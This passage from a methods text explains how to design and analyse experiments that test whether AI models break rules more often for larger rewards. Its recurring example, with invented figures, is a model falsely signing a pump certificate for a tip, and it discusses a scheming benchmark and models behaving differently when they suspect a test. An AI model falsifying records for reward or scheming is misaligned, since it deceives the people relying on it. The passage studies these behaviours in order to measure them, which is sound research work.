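Defection was always "Option A", so the options were not fully counterbalanced. If a model defaults to the first label when penalties are small and reasons more carefully as they grow, its defection rate will fall even if the choice it would make after careful reasoning never changes.

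The statistical test is also weaker than it looks. The classifier made confident predictions for 2,914 agents, but the test has 3,828 observations because an agent whose moves fit two or three strategies is counted two or three times. The test also treats the two players in a game as independent, as Huynh and colleagues acknowledge. Even so, the stakes explained only 2.5 percent of the variance in strategy.

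### A change of position that looked like a change of stakes

In the experiment by Polachek and colleagues, each player either kept a sum or gave it up so that the other player received double. The sum was 100, 200 or 400 yen. The researchers put all three games into one prompt, in one of four orders, and queried each of four models 400 times. They then repeated the experiment with a second, nearly identical set of instructions.

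Japanese students in the original study cooperated much less when the stakes were higher. GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant change between 100 and 400 yen, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro cooperated slightly more at 400. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the test statistic and sample size imply a rise of at most about 11 percentage points.

A game's position in the sequence mattered far more. In every order, GPT-3.5 Turbo's cooperation fell from 75–85 percent in the first game to 20–30 percent in the last. GPT-4 and Gemini also cooperated most in the first game and least in the third, whatever the stakes. The second set of instructions made little difference except to GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the other three models, it slightly lowered average cooperation but did not change how they responded to stakes.

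Incomplete counterbalancing can make such a position effect look like a response to stakes. According to the paper's description of its method, the smallest stake came first in two orders and last in the other two. If cooperation were 80 percent in the first game, 70 in the second and 25 in the third, regardless of the stake, the smallest stake would average 52.5 percent and the largest about 61, so cooperation would seem to rise with the stakes. A later passage lists one of the orders differently, which would remove this particular imbalance. Using all six possible orders would avoid the problem, as would putting one game in each prompt.

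### Neutral edits as a comparison

A fixed template limits what changes, but it does not show how much the model would have reacted to any other small change. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When the researchers instead reworded one sentence and kept the gender the same, the model changed 14.1 percent of its answers, about seven fewer. Without this comparison, the first result would look like gender bias.

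They also reanalysed an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and style of writing. When they used paraphrases as the comparison, only 5 of 120 tests were significant, and chance alone would produce about six at a 5 percent threshold. With the same method, they found a clear gender bias in how models guess people's occupations from short biographies, so the method can still detect real effects.

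Researchers running an incentive experiment should compare changes in the rate, or the slopes, because the share of changed answers ignores direction. If a larger tip changes 15 answers in 100 from WAIT to SIGN, while a paraphrase changes 8 to SIGN and 7 to WAIT, both have changed 15 answers, but the tip has raised the signing rate by 15 percentage points and the paraphrase by one.

Different neutral edits test different explanations:

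| Neutral edit | Example in the pump prompt | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Greeting | "Hello." at the start | Any added text has this effect |
| Changed separator | A line break between two sentences | Any change of layout has this effect |
| Irrelevant number | "The pump's file number is 10,000." | The model reacts to large numerals |
| Same sum, paid to nobody | "The $10,000 tip has been withdrawn, so nobody will receive it." | The model reacts to talk of large tips |

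The last two edits are the most useful, because the researcher can vary them along with the stakes. In the file-number edit, the tip stays at $100 while the file number rises from 10 to 10,000. This gives a placebo slope, the change in signing per step when only an irrelevant number grows. *Are LLMs Ready for Conflict Monitoring?* (2026) includes a similar control, replacing "two" with "three" in descriptions of events, alongside swaps such as "said" for "stated".

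In the four-level pump experiment, signing rose by 7.2 points per step. If the placebo slope were 3 points per step, the incentive would account for the remaining 4.2. Both slopes have sampling noise, so with 100 runs per level their difference has a standard error of 2.9 points, and 4.2 is no longer clearly above zero. A control therefore needs about as many runs as the experiment. Subtracting the placebo slope also assumes that a large number has the same effect in a file number as in a tip.

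A neutral edit should give the model no new reason to sign or to wait. "The pump costs $10,000" would break this rule, since an expensive pump is a reason to be careful. For exam questions, Romanou and colleagues required that the correct answer stay the same. That rule doesn't work here because the correct answer is WAIT at every tip, so even raising the tip would count as neutral.

### Matching the edits to the stakes

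The range across neutral edits, like the spread across prompt formats, grows with the number tried. If the edits' true effects are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 3 points, the expected range is about 6 points for four edits and 11 for twenty. A 9-point range across four tips would look large compared with the range for four edits and small compared with the range for twenty, although the model's sensitivity is the same in both cases.

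Comparing standard deviations avoids this, because a standard deviation does not grow systematically with the number of edits. A researcher with twenty edits can also draw many random sets of four edits and count how often a set's range is at least as large as the range across the four tips.

The neutral edits should also change about as much text as the change in stakes does. Yang and colleagues had a language model write paraphrases that changed nearly the same share of tokens as the gender swap. When the model could not match the share closely, they chose a version that changed less, so that an overly extensive paraphrase could not hide a real effect. Replacing "$10" with "$1,000" changes one short phrase, so a full rewrite of the pump prompt would be too demanding a comparison.

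### What the model infers from a stake

A neutral edit cannot rule out that the model reads a live offer of $10,000 as a sign, for example, that the client is desperate, the pump is faulty, or the scenario is a test.

*The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior* (Gui and Toubia, 2023) showed that changing a price in a prompt can also change what a model assumes about other facts. The researchers gave GPT-4o mini a price for each of 40 grocery products and asked it to fill in other details. When they raised the price, the model also gave a higher price for the shopper's last purchase, a higher price for the competing product and more days until expiry. When they asked whether the simulated shopper would buy, purchases first rose with the price and then fell, whereas among about 1,000 real people they only fell. The changes in assumed facts could explain the model's pattern, though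 the experiment doesn't prove that they caused it.

In their account, this happens because the prompt is ambiguous. "The price is $8" could mean that an experimenter set the price at random or that the shopper found it on the shelf. In a real shop, a high price is evidence about the brand, the store and the competition. The two readings have different answers, so a model that gives one answer must be wrong under one of them, however capable it is.

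A researcher can look for such inferences with negative control outcomes, which are answers that the treatment should not affect. In *The Illusion of Intervention*, Lin, Yun and colleagues (2026) asked simulated people about their race and citizenship. A film recommender's enthusiasm cannot change a viewer's race, but the simulated viewers' answers often differed between an enthusiastic and a critical recommender. For the pump, the researcher could ask in separate runs how old the pump is and whether it has failed before. If the model describes an older pump when the tip is larger, the tip has changed the situation the model assumes as well as the reward. Sampling noise will also cause some difference, so the researcher should compare two batches of runs at the same tip.

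Stating the missing facts in the prompt can create new problems. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a competing drink, the simulated shoppers chose only by comparing prices, buying Coca-Cola whenever it cost no more than its competitor and never otherwise. In another test, adding personal details made the predictions more accurate at first, then less accurate. Lin and colleagues found that general details such as region and income sometimes increased the unwanted differences, while details chosen for the particular question usually reduced them.

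Gui and Toubia had more success when they told the model that the price was random, which reduced GPT-4o mini's average error from 0.53 to 0.40. This approach suits studies in which the model predicts what other people will do. In a test of the model's own honesty, saying that the tip was random would reveal that it is part of an experiment, and the model might behave better for that reason.

In the pump prompt, a researcher could add that the tip comes from a fixed company budget and has nothing to do with the pump's condition. This keeps the model from treating the tip as a clue about the pump, but it also makes the tip sound like approved policy, which may make signing seem more acceptable. The researcher should run the prompt with and without the added sentence at every tip size and report both slopes.

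## Running many prompt variants

To learn how a model responds to tips in general, not just under one template, a researcher can write many templates and run each one at every tip amount. The researcher then treats the templates as a sample of all those that could have presented the same incentive.

### Why psychologists sample their stimuli

Psychologists worked on the same problem decades before language models existed. Suppose a researcher tests whether people remember words better under one condition than another. The participants are a sample of the people who might have taken part, which makes them what statisticians call a random factor, so the researcher checks whether the difference between conditions is large compared with the variation between people. The words on the list are also a sample of the words that might have been used. But Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017), in *Experiments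 with More Than One Random Factor*, point out that the usual analysis ignores the variation between words because it averages each person's score over the whole list.

This produces too many false positives. If a few words on the list happen to suit one condition, they shift every participant's score in the same direction, so testing more participants does not help. Judd and colleagues cite Clark's 1973 warning about this and suspect that the mistake explains many failed replications. Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, tests of this kind could have at least ten times the intended false positive rate. With a 5 percent threshold, that would mean a false finding in at least half of all experiments where the conditions make no difference. In the earlier example, the pump experiment with one template had a false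 positive rate of 44 percent.

According to *The generalizability crisis*, few psychologists treat stimuli, tasks or research sites as random factors, even when they clearly intend to generalise over them. In an incentive experiment, the prompt templates correspond to the stimuli and the repeated runs to the participants, although runs vary less than people because they differ only by sampling noise.

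The same reasoning applies to replications. *Replicating Studies in Which Samples of Participants Respond to Samples of Stimuli* recommends using new but comparable stimuli, and often more of them. A laboratory that reruns the original pump prompt on the same model will probably find the same slope, including any part of it that is specific to that template.

Researchers cannot draw templates at random from all possible ones, because no list of them exists. *ReliableEval* (Lior, Habba and colleagues, 2025) defines the population as every version of a test that keeps its meaning, with all versions equally likely. This population is too large to list, so the paper samples from versions that existing software can generate. Strictly speaking, the results apply only to the kind of template that the software produces. Researchers should therefore report how they generated their templates, and preferably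 use more than one method.

### Writing templates that offer the same incentive

Before writing any templates, the researcher should list the facts that each one must convey. For the pump, these are the 60 minutes required, the 40 minutes elapsed, the two options, the size of the tip, and the condition that the model gets the tip for sending the signed certificate now. The researcher should also list what the templates must not add, such as a hint that the client approves or that somebody is checking, and can then vary everything else.

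A paraphrase can break these rules and still look harmless:

| Paraphrase | What changed |
|---|---|
| "You will receive a $10 tip once you have signed the certificate." | Waiting another 20 minutes also earns the tip |
| "We'd be glad to have the signed certificate now, and there's $10 in it for you." | Somebody is asking the model to sign |
| "You may receive a tip of $10 if you send the signed certificate now." | The tip is no longer certain |

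With rule-based generation, such as the format grammar of Sclar and colleagues, the researcher knows exactly how any two templates differ. This takes few resources, but all the templates contain the same sentences. A language model can rewrite the sentences themselves. In *State of What Art?*, Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5 to produce about 5,000 paraphrases of task instructions. Sometimes they asked it to reword the instructions, and sometimes to describe the task first and then write new instructions from the description. A member of the team judged 90 percent of the paraphrases valid for a set of simple word puzzles and 84 percent for a set of harder tasks. No method was best on both sets.

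Writing templates by hand takes longer. Du, Liang and colleagues (2026) wrote 20 for each of two tests in *On the Stability of Prompt Ranking in Large Language Model Evaluation*. Some of their templates also gave different guidance on how to reason, which would not be a neutral edit in the pump scenario. A good compromise is to have several people independently write the scenario from the list of facts, then use a model and a grammar to vary each version.

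Someone other than the writer should check every template against the list, without knowing how the model behaved under it. A checker who knows that the model showed no response to tips under the form template can easily find a reason why a form is an unfair way to offer a tip. Including a few deliberately faulty templates, like those in the table, shows whether the checkers are paying attention.

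Even careful checkers disagree about doubtful paraphrases. In the study by Mizrahi and colleagues, a second person checked 375 of the paraphrases and agreed with the first on 92 percent of those for the harder tasks. But most paraphrases were clearly fine, and the published figures imply that the two agreed on little more than a third of those that at least one of them rejected.

Incentive experiments still need their paraphrases checked by hand, although Mizrahi and colleagues found that removing invalid paraphrases barely changed the ranking of models, and suggest that such checks may be unnecessary. The ranking probably held because every model received the same faulty paraphrases, which affected all the scores in a similar way. But a faulty paraphrase can distort the slope measured in an incentive experiment. If one template in ten loses the link between signing early and getting the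 tip, its slope may be zero while the others have slopes of 7 points per step. The average then falls to 6.3, and the slopes have a standard deviation of 2.1 points that comes from the faulty template rather than from the model's sensitivity to wording.

The researcher should fix the templates before seeing any results and run every template at every tip. Shuffling the order of the runs prevents an unannounced update to the model from affecting one tip more than another. If the researcher later drops templates because they "didn't work", the dropped templates will mostly be those with flat or falling slopes, so the average slope of the rest will be too steep.

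### Near-duplicates

Twenty templates may contain little more information than one if they are all light rewordings of the same original. Suppose the slopes of independently written templates have a standard deviation of 3.4 points per step, and the twenty reworded templates share 90 percent of that variance. Their slopes will then have a standard deviation of only about 1.1 points. Dividing this by √20 gives a standard error of 0.24 points, but the true error is about 3.2 points, nearly as large as the 3.4 points for a single template.

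When Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024) needed many versions of a grading prompt for *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, they had ChatGPT generate 10,000, then deleted versions that were too similar to one another, which left 100.

Similar prompts can still have very different effects. In one of the word puzzles that Mizrahi and colleagues used, replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered one Flan-T5 model's accuracy by 28 points on average and raised a larger Flan-T5 model's by 46. Deleting similar versions also leaves a higher share of unusual wordings, which may exaggerate the variance. It is safer to record which original each template came from and treat the originals as the sample. If twenty templates come from four originals, the researcher averages the slopes of the templates from each original and calculates the standard error from the four averages.

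### Averages, extremes and borrowed strength

Researchers who test capabilities already have several ways to summarise results from many prompts. Mizrahi and colleagues argue that the right summary depends on what it is for. A company that builds one fixed prompt into a product can choose the best one, so it should compare models by their highest score. A developer who wants to describe a model in general should report the average. These two scores can differ greatly. Falcon-7B and Vicuna-13B both scored 74 percent on a rhyming task with their best instruction, but averaged 17 and 15 percent over all instructions.

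The average slope is the relevant summary for the claim that a model misbehaves more when it has more to gain. A safety team might also want the steepest slope, because a single dangerous prompt can do harm. But the steepest measured slope is steep partly by chance. If twenty templates all had a true slope of 4 points per step and the researcher ran each 20 times per tip, the steepest measured slope would be about 10. The researcher should run the steepest template again and report only the new result.

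Du and colleagues found a similar problem when they ranked 20 prompts by accuracy on five random subsets of each test. With Qwen2.5-7B and subsets of 200 MMLU questions, the rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, yet four different prompts came first across the five subsets. Bad prompts were easy to recognise, but the order of the good ones depended on the questions. In an incentive experiment, the template with the steepest slope may likewise change with the scenarios.

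Testing every template on every question is expensive. The method of Maia Polo and colleagues, called PromptEval, tests a small share of the combinations and estimates the rest. In its basic form it uses the Rasch model from educational testing, in which

probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − d))),

where θ describes how much the template helps and d is the difficulty of the question. This formula lets the researcher use what a template did on some questions to predict its effect on others, which statisticians call borrowing strength. In the pump scenario, for example, changing from the paragraph to the form raised the signing rate from 20 to 44 percent at the $10 tip. If another scenario has a rate of 50 percent with the paragraph, the same shift in log odds predicts 76 percent with the form.

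The method estimated how MMLU scores varied across 100 templates, using about as many tests as it would take to evaluate two templates fully. It needed few tests to estimate the median accurately, but more to estimate the best and worst scores.

Using the basic formula for an incentive experiment would be a mistake, because it assumes that a template shifts every answer by the same amount in log odds. If a researcher simply added the tip to it, the formula would give every template the same slope and fill in the untested combinations accordingly, so the experiment would assume the answer to its own question. Each template needs a slope of its own:

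log odds of signing = template shift + scenario shift + (common slope + slope deviation) × x,

where x is the coded tip. The sampling plan needs a change too. PromptEval keeps the number of tests balanced across templates and across questions but leaves most combinations empty. In an incentive experiment, whenever the researcher tests a template on a scenario, it should be at all the tips, so that the template shift still cancels.

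Grading prompts need variants too. When Maia Polo and colleagues had GPT-4o mini grade four language models using 100 grading prompts, 36 percent of the prompts changed the models' ranking.

### Choosing the number of templates

Lior and colleagues offer a procedure for choosing how many prompts to test. The researcher first sets a tolerance, such as at least a 90 percent chance that the average accuracy is within 1 point of the true average. In a pilot, a reference model then answers the test under 100 prompts. The researcher draws many subsets of these prompts and finds the smallest subset size that meets the tolerance, using the average over all 100 as the true average. If that size is near 100, the pilot was too small, since a subset containing almost all the prompts will have nearly the same average as the full set.

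Lior and colleagues suggest using a reference model that is cheap to run to estimate how many prompts are needed, and found that a small Llama model gave a safe upper limit for a larger one. But across the five models they compared, the standard deviation of MMLU accuracy across prompts ranged from less than 1 point to almost 6. By the usual normal approximation, the most variable model would need about 84 prompts to meet the tolerance, and the least variable would need one or two.

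For an incentive experiment, the pilot has to measure the variance of the slopes rather than the scores, and it should use the model under study. If a cheap model never signs, its slope is zero under every template, which would suggest that one template is enough.

Suppose a pilot with ten templates, five tips and 40 runs per cell gives slopes with a standard deviation of 4.1 points per step, or a variance of 16.8. If the signing rate is about 30 percent, sampling noise accounts for 5.3 of this, which leaves 11.5 for wording. With F templates and n runs per cell, the average slope then has a variance of

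(11.5 + 210/n) / F.

To get a standard error of 1 point per step, the researcher can choose among these designs:

| Runs per cell | Templates needed | Total runs |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 17 | 3,400 |
| 10 | 33 | 1,650 |
| 5 | 54 | 1,350 |
| 1 | 222 | 1,110 |

Even with unlimited runs, the experiment would need 12 templates. If writing and checking a template costs as much as c runs, and there are K tips, the total cost is lowest with √((210/11.5) × (c/K)) runs per cell. With c = 100 and K = 5, this gives about 19 runs per cell, which requires 23 templates.

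Ten pilot templates give only a rough estimate of the variance. The 95 percent confidence interval around the estimate of 16.8 extends from about 8 to 56, so with 10 runs per cell the experiment might need between 24 and 72 templates. The researcher can plan for a number near the top of that range, or add templates in batches until the standard error is small enough. The researcher should not use the slope to decide when to stop, because stopping as soon as it becomes significant would produce more false positives.

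### More templates or more scenarios

All these templates describe the same pump. A claim that a model breaks rules more often for larger rewards covers a range of scenarios as well as wordings, and larger rewards may increase rule-breaking more for pump certificates than for, say, expense reports.

Suppose slopes differ between scenarios with a standard deviation of 4 points. With 33 templates for the pump scenario and 10 runs per cell, the standard error is 1 point for the pump slope but 4.1 points for the average slope across scenarios in general. Spreading the same 33 templates over 11 scenarios, three to each, reduces the latter to 1.6 points. Using 33 scenarios with one template each reduces it to 1.2.

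When a claim covers many situations, new scenarios are more useful than new templates, unless they take much more work to write. But with one template per scenario, the researcher cannot tell whether a flat slope comes from the scenario or from its wording. Two or three templates per scenario let the researcher separate the two. A company that only wants to know about its own pump software should put all its effort into templates for that one scenario.

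### Scenarios chosen because a model misbehaved

Writers of scenarios often keep the ones that produce misbehaviour. For *SchemeArena*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2026) had language models write scenarios in which an agent uses tools to do an ordinary task. They ran several models on each scenario, with a long-term goal in the prompt and a light hint to pursue it, and kept the scenario if at least one model schemed. The resulting benchmark has 400 scenarios, which the researchers can run with or without the goal and the hint.

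Such a filter makes sense because researchers cannot learn what makes misbehaviour more common from a scenario in which no model misbehaves. But the rates then describe scenarios that had already led some model to scheme, so they are likely to be higher than in a random set.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose a researcher has 1,000 candidate scenarios. With a goal and a hint, every model misbehaves 30 percent of the time in half of the scenarios and 2 percent of the time in the other half. Without the goal and the hint, the rate is 2 percent in all of them. The researcher runs four models once on each scenario with the goal and the hint, then keeps the scenarios in which at least one model misbehaves, which is about 419.

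| Scenarios and runs | With goal and hint | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 candidates | 16% | 2% | 14 points |
| The 419 kept, new runs | 27% | 2% | 25 points |
| The 419 kept, using the runs that selected them | 38% | 2% | 36 points |

The rise from 14 to 25 points reflects a real difference between scenarios, since the filter mostly keeps those in which the goal and the hint matter. The further rise to 36 points is not real. A scenario passes the filter partly because of its true rate of misbehaviour and partly because the model happened to misbehave on that run, and that chance result does not carry over to new runs. When the researcher reruns the kept scenarios, the rate falls from 38 to 27 percent even with the same prompt. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme measurements to be followed by less extreme ones.

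Regression to the mean can also make a model seem to respond to stakes when it doesn't. If a researcher selects scenarios with a high rate of bad behaviour at a tip of $10,000, reuses those runs, and adds new runs only for smaller tips, the rate will seem to jump at $10,000 even if the model ignores money. If the researcher selects at $10 instead, larger tips will seem to improve behaviour. Using new runs for every tip, including the one used for selection, removes the error.

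New runs do not make the kept scenarios representative, but a sample of the discarded ones can help estimate the rate for all the candidates. In the example, the 581 discarded scenarios would have a rate of about 8 percent with the goal and the hint. Averaging this with the 27 percent for the kept scenarios, weighted by the number of scenarios in each group, gives the correct overall rate of 16 percent.

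The original template in an incentive experiment is often the one in which somebody first noticed the misbehaviour, so it was in effect selected for showing a strong response. If its paraphrases show a weaker response, the reason may be regression to the mean rather than brittleness. The researcher should treat the original as part of the pilot and leave it out of the average slope.

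## Statistical tests for trend and for departures from it

After running every template at every tip, a researcher has a table of signing rates and must decide whether the rates rise with the size of the tip. Standard tests can produce very different results from the same table, mainly because they treat the templates differently. Most of them also test for an overall slope, and the rates can have a clear upward slope without rising at every increase in the tip.

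### One data set and six tests

Suppose a researcher runs five templates of the pump prompt 100 times at each of four tips and gets these invented percentages of false certificates:

| Template | $10 | $100 | $1,000 | $10,000 | Slope (points per step) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 14 | 18 | 25 | +4.9 |
| B | 30 | 28 | 35 | 41 | +4.0 |
| C | 5 | 9 | 8 | 15 | +2.9 |
| D | 22 | 27 | 31 | 30 | +2.8 |
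| E | 50 | 46 | 44 | 41 | −2.9 |
| Average | 23.4 | 24.8 | 27.2 | 30.4 | +2.34 |

The slopes are least-squares estimates, with the tips coded as −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, so the sum of squares S is 5. The average rises at every step, but template E falls at every step.

Six tests for a trend give the results below. Each p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the tip had no effect.

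| Test | What it compares | Result | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cochran–Armitage | Total signings at each tip | z = 2.65 | 0.008 |
| Mixed-effects logistic model | Log odds, with a separate slope for each template | z ≈ 2.0 | 0.05 |
| Page's L | Ranks of the four tips within each template | z = 1.86 | 0.07 |
| Resampling whole templates | Average slope in random sets of templates | 4.8% of averages at or below zero | 0.10 |
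| t-test on template slopes | Average slope against the scatter of slopes | t = 1.71 | 0.16 |
| Jonckheere–Terpstra on the 20 rates | Each rate against all rates at lower tips | z = 0.84 | 0.40 |

A researcher who was free to choose the test afterwards could report anything from strong evidence to none.

### Tests on pooled rates

The Cochran–Armitage test, which goes back to a paper by Armitage in 1955, is common in toxicology and genetics. It adds up the signings at each tip and ignores which template they came from. Here the totals are 117, 124, 136 and 152 out of 500. The test statistic is

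z = (sum of x × signings) / √(p(1−p) × n × S),

where p is the overall rate of 26.45 percent and n is the 500 runs at each tip. The numerator is 58.5 and the denominator is 22.1, which gives 2.65.

The test assumes that all 2,000 runs are independent, so it accounts only for sampling noise. That is reasonable if the claim concerns only these five prompts. Differences in level between templates don't invalidate the test in a crossed design. They make it slightly conservative, and a version that compares tips only within templates gives a z of 2.77. But the test can't support a claim about templates in general, because it doesn't account for how much the slope would change with a new set of five.

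The Jonckheere–Terpstra test, which Jonckheere published in 1954, uses only the order of the stakes. For each pair of tips, it counts how often an observation at the higher tip exceeds one at the lower tip. It assumes the observations at different tips are independent. On the 2,000 individual decisions, it gives the same z as the Cochran–Armitage test, because the groups are equal in size and each decision is either SIGN or WAIT.

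Applying the test to the 20 rates gives a much weaker result. For example, it compares template E's 50 percent at $10 with template C's 15 percent at $10,000 and counts this as evidence against a rise. Of the 150 comparisons, 87.5 go upwards (a tie counts as half), compared with 75 expected by chance. Most of the comparisons reflect differences between templates rather than between tips. This version suits an experiment in which each tip has its own set of templates, but it loses the main advantage of a crossed design, which is that tips can be compared within the same template.

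### Tests that keep each template together

Page's L, from a 1963 paper, ranks the tips separately within each template. In template B the rates of 30, 28, 35 and 41 become ranks 2, 1, 3 and 4. Adding the ranks over the five templates gives 9, 11, 14 and 16 for the four tips, and

L = 1×9 + 2×11 + 3×14 + 4×16 = 137.

If the tip had no effect, L would average 125 with a standard deviation of 6.45, so the observed L has a z-score of 1.86. Counting all possible rankings gives an exact p-value of 0.037 for a rise and 0.074 for a change in either direction. The result is therefore significant at the usual 5 percent level only if the researcher decided to test for a rise before seeing the data.

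Ranking removes the differences in level but also discards the size of each change, so template B's dip of 2 points counts as much as a dip of 20 would. The p-value is valid only if all 24 orders are equally likely within each template, which fails when templates have their own slopes. If tips raise signing under half of all possible templates and lower it under the other half, L can vary up to 1.7 times as much as the formula assumes, and the test will produce too many significant trends.

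The t-test on template slopes treats each template as a single observation. The five slopes average 2.34 points with a standard deviation of 3.05, so the standard error is 3.05/√5, or 1.37, and t is 1.71. The scatter between slopes already includes wording and sampling noise, so the researcher doesn't need to separate them. The test assumes that the templates are independent draws and that their slopes are roughly normally distributed. With only 4 degrees of freedom (the number of templates minus one), t would have to reach 2.78 to be significant at the 5 percent level. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from −1.5 to 6.1 points per step.

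Current guidance on testing models recommends much the same thing under the name of clustered standard errors. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) considers exams whose questions come in groups, such as several questions about one passage. Treating these questions as independent makes a score look more precise than it is. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, the clustered standard error was 1.34 points, about three times the usual 0.44. On RACE-H, another reading test, the clustered error was only 10 percent larger than the usual one. *evalci* (2026), a Python library, computes clustered standard errors and provides corrections for testing many models.

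In the pump experiment each template is a cluster. The same approach applied to the slope gives a standard error of

√(sum of squared deviations of the template slopes from their average) / F = √37.3 / 5 = 1.22 points,

compared with 0.88 when only sampling noise counts. Multiplying by √(5/4), a correction for having few clusters, gives the 1.37 of the t-test. For the average signing rate, as opposed to the slope, clustering raises the standard error from 1.0 to 5.6 points. The difference shows how much of the wording error the crossed design has removed.

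Miller also suggests removing sampling noise altogether by reading the model's probability of SIGN directly instead of counting signatures, which is often possible when the answer is a single token. In this example, that would reduce the standard error of the slope from 1.37 to about 1.07. Setting the temperature to zero is not a substitute, because the model would then always give its more probable answer. Templates A to D would produce WAIT at every tip and show no response to the stakes.

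The cluster bootstrap draws five templates at random with replacement from the original five, keeps all four rates of each, and recalculates the average slope. Doing this many times shows how much the average slope depends on the choice of templates. It is zero or negative in 4.8 percent of the possible draws, and the middle 95 percent of values run from −0.4 to 4.2, a much narrower range than the t-test's interval. The method understates the uncertainty because its draws cannot include a wording more extreme than the original five.

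A stricter version of the test flips the sign of each template's slope, assuming that slopes are equally likely to be positive or negative if tips have no effect. Eight of the 32 possible sign combinations give an average at least as far from zero as the observed 2.34, so the p-value is 0.25.

### A model of all the runs

A mixed-effects logistic model uses every run and works in log odds, with a shift and a slope deviation for each template. An approximate fit, based on the five separate logistic slopes, gives a common slope of 0.16 per step with a standard error of 0.08, so each tenfold rise in the tip multiplies the odds of signing by about 1.17. Omitting the slope deviations, an easy mistake in standard software, raises z from about 2.0 to 2.7. Even with the slope deviations included, the usual p-value is too small because it assumes a large number of templates. Using a t distribution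 with 4 degrees of freedom raises it from 0.05 to about 0.11.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) recommends a Bayesian version of this model for AI evaluations. Its main attraction is partial pooling, which moves each group's estimate towards the overall average, and moves noisier estimates further. In the pump data, about half of the variance in template E's measured slope would come from sampling noise, so partial pooling would move the slope from −2.9 to about −0.5.

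Luettgau and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute argue that such models remain reliable with fewer than 20 data points, where t-tests become doubtful. *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* supports this with a comparison on an agent benchmark, in which estimates of the effect of reasoning changed a quarter as much under the hierarchical model as under the cluster bootstrap when the amount of data varied. But stable estimates can still be wrong. Five templates provide little information about how much slopes vary in general, so the result depends partly on the prior, the range of values the researcher considers plausible beforehand. The researcher should report the result under more than one prior.

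A study with several scenarios needs another level in the model. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) divides agent tests into scenarios, instances and repeated samples to separate random variation in execution from differences between tasks. For the pump test, the templates could serve as instances and the runs as samples.

### What the falling template means

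Template E causes most of the disagreement between the tests. Without it, the average slope would be 3.65 points, t would be 7.3 and the p-value would be 0.005. Including it lowers the average by about a third and nearly triples the standard error. The lower average affects both tests, but the larger standard error affects only the t-test, not the Cochran–Armitage test.

The data for this template are too weak to show that it reverses the response. Its slope of −2.9 has a standard error of 2.2 from sampling noise alone, so the true slope could be zero or even slightly positive. The evidence that the five slopes differ from one another is stronger. A test for differences beyond sampling noise gives a p-value of 0.01 in log odds, though 0.08 in percentage points. The response therefore probably depends on the wording, but the experiment hasn't shown that any wording makes the model more honest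 as the tip grows.

Rerunning template E 400 times at each tip would reduce the standard error of its slope to 1.1 points. The researcher should also recheck the template against the list of facts and write new templates that share its distinctive features. Dropping template E because it spoils the result would make the average slope too steep.

### Raw or logarithmic stakes

All the calculations so far treat each tenfold increase as one step, which is equivalent to using the logarithm of the tip. On the raw dollar scale, $10, $100 and $1,000 are almost the same point, so the slope depends mostly on the difference between $10,000 and the rest. For the five templates, switching to raw dollars lowers the Cochran–Armitage z only from 2.65 to 2.42.

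The choice between the raw and logarithmic scales matters more when the response levels off. Suppose a model is run 100 times at each tip, and signs in 20 percent of runs at $10 and 40 percent at each of the three larger tips. The trend test gives a z of 1.4 on the raw scale and 2.8 on the logarithmic scale. Comparing $10 with the three larger tips combined gives a z of 3.6.

Hothorn and Schaarschmidt (2020), in *A modified Armitage test for more than a linear trend on proportions*, show the same problem in a drug trial. An antifungal cream cured 36 percent of patients at a dose of zero and 79, 69 and 65 percent at three increasing strengths. A trend test on the raw doses gave a p-value of 0.14, and tests on their ranks and logarithms gave 0.07. Comparing the zero dose with all the others combined gave a p-value below 0.001.

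They recommend fitting the raw, ranked and logarithmic scales together and correcting the p-value for having picked the strongest result. The correction is small because the three tests are highly correlated. In their data on tumours in mice, choosing the best of nine combinations of scale and effect measure raised the p-value only from 0.0007 to 0.0013. In an incentive experiment, it is simplest to choose one scale in advance and report the others as a check. A prompt with no tip needs separate treatment on the logarithmic scale because zero has no logarithm.

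### Rising overall and rising at every step

Hothorn and Schaarschmidt point out that the Cochran–Armitage test checks whether the slope of a straight line differs from zero, although textbooks often present it as a test for rates that rise in order. *The Page test is not a trend test* (Stadler, 2017) uses simulated data to demonstrate a similar limitation in Page's L. In one simulation, only the first of ten conditions differed from the others, and with ten repetitions the test was significant 88 percent of the time. In another, the values jumped after the third condition and then fell at every later step, but the test still found a significant rise in 99 percent of cases.

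A researcher who wants to claim monotonicity therefore has to check the shape of the trend. Isotonic regression finds the non-decreasing sequence closest to the data by averaging neighbouring values that are out of order. For example, Template C's rates of 5, 9, 8 and 15 become 5, 8.5, 8.5 and 15. If the original rates lie much further from the fitted ones than sampling noise would produce, the researcher can reject a monotonic rise.

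For template E, the fitted sequence is 45.25 percent at every tip. Its distance from the measured rates gives a p-value of about 0.40, so the test does not reject a non-decreasing response even though the measured rate falls at every step. The same rates with 400 runs per cell would give a p-value of about 0.04. A non-significant test of monotonicity is therefore poor evidence that a response is monotonic, especially in a small experiment.

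Testing the steps one by one can give positive evidence. The average rate across the five templates rises by 1.4, 2.4 and 3.2 points at the three steps. None of these rises differs significantly from zero in a t-test across templates, so the researcher can't claim that the rate rises at every step. But the one-sided 95 percent lower limits are −2.5, −1.2 and −1.4 points, so the researcher can claim that the average rate doesn't fall by more than about 2.5 points at any step.

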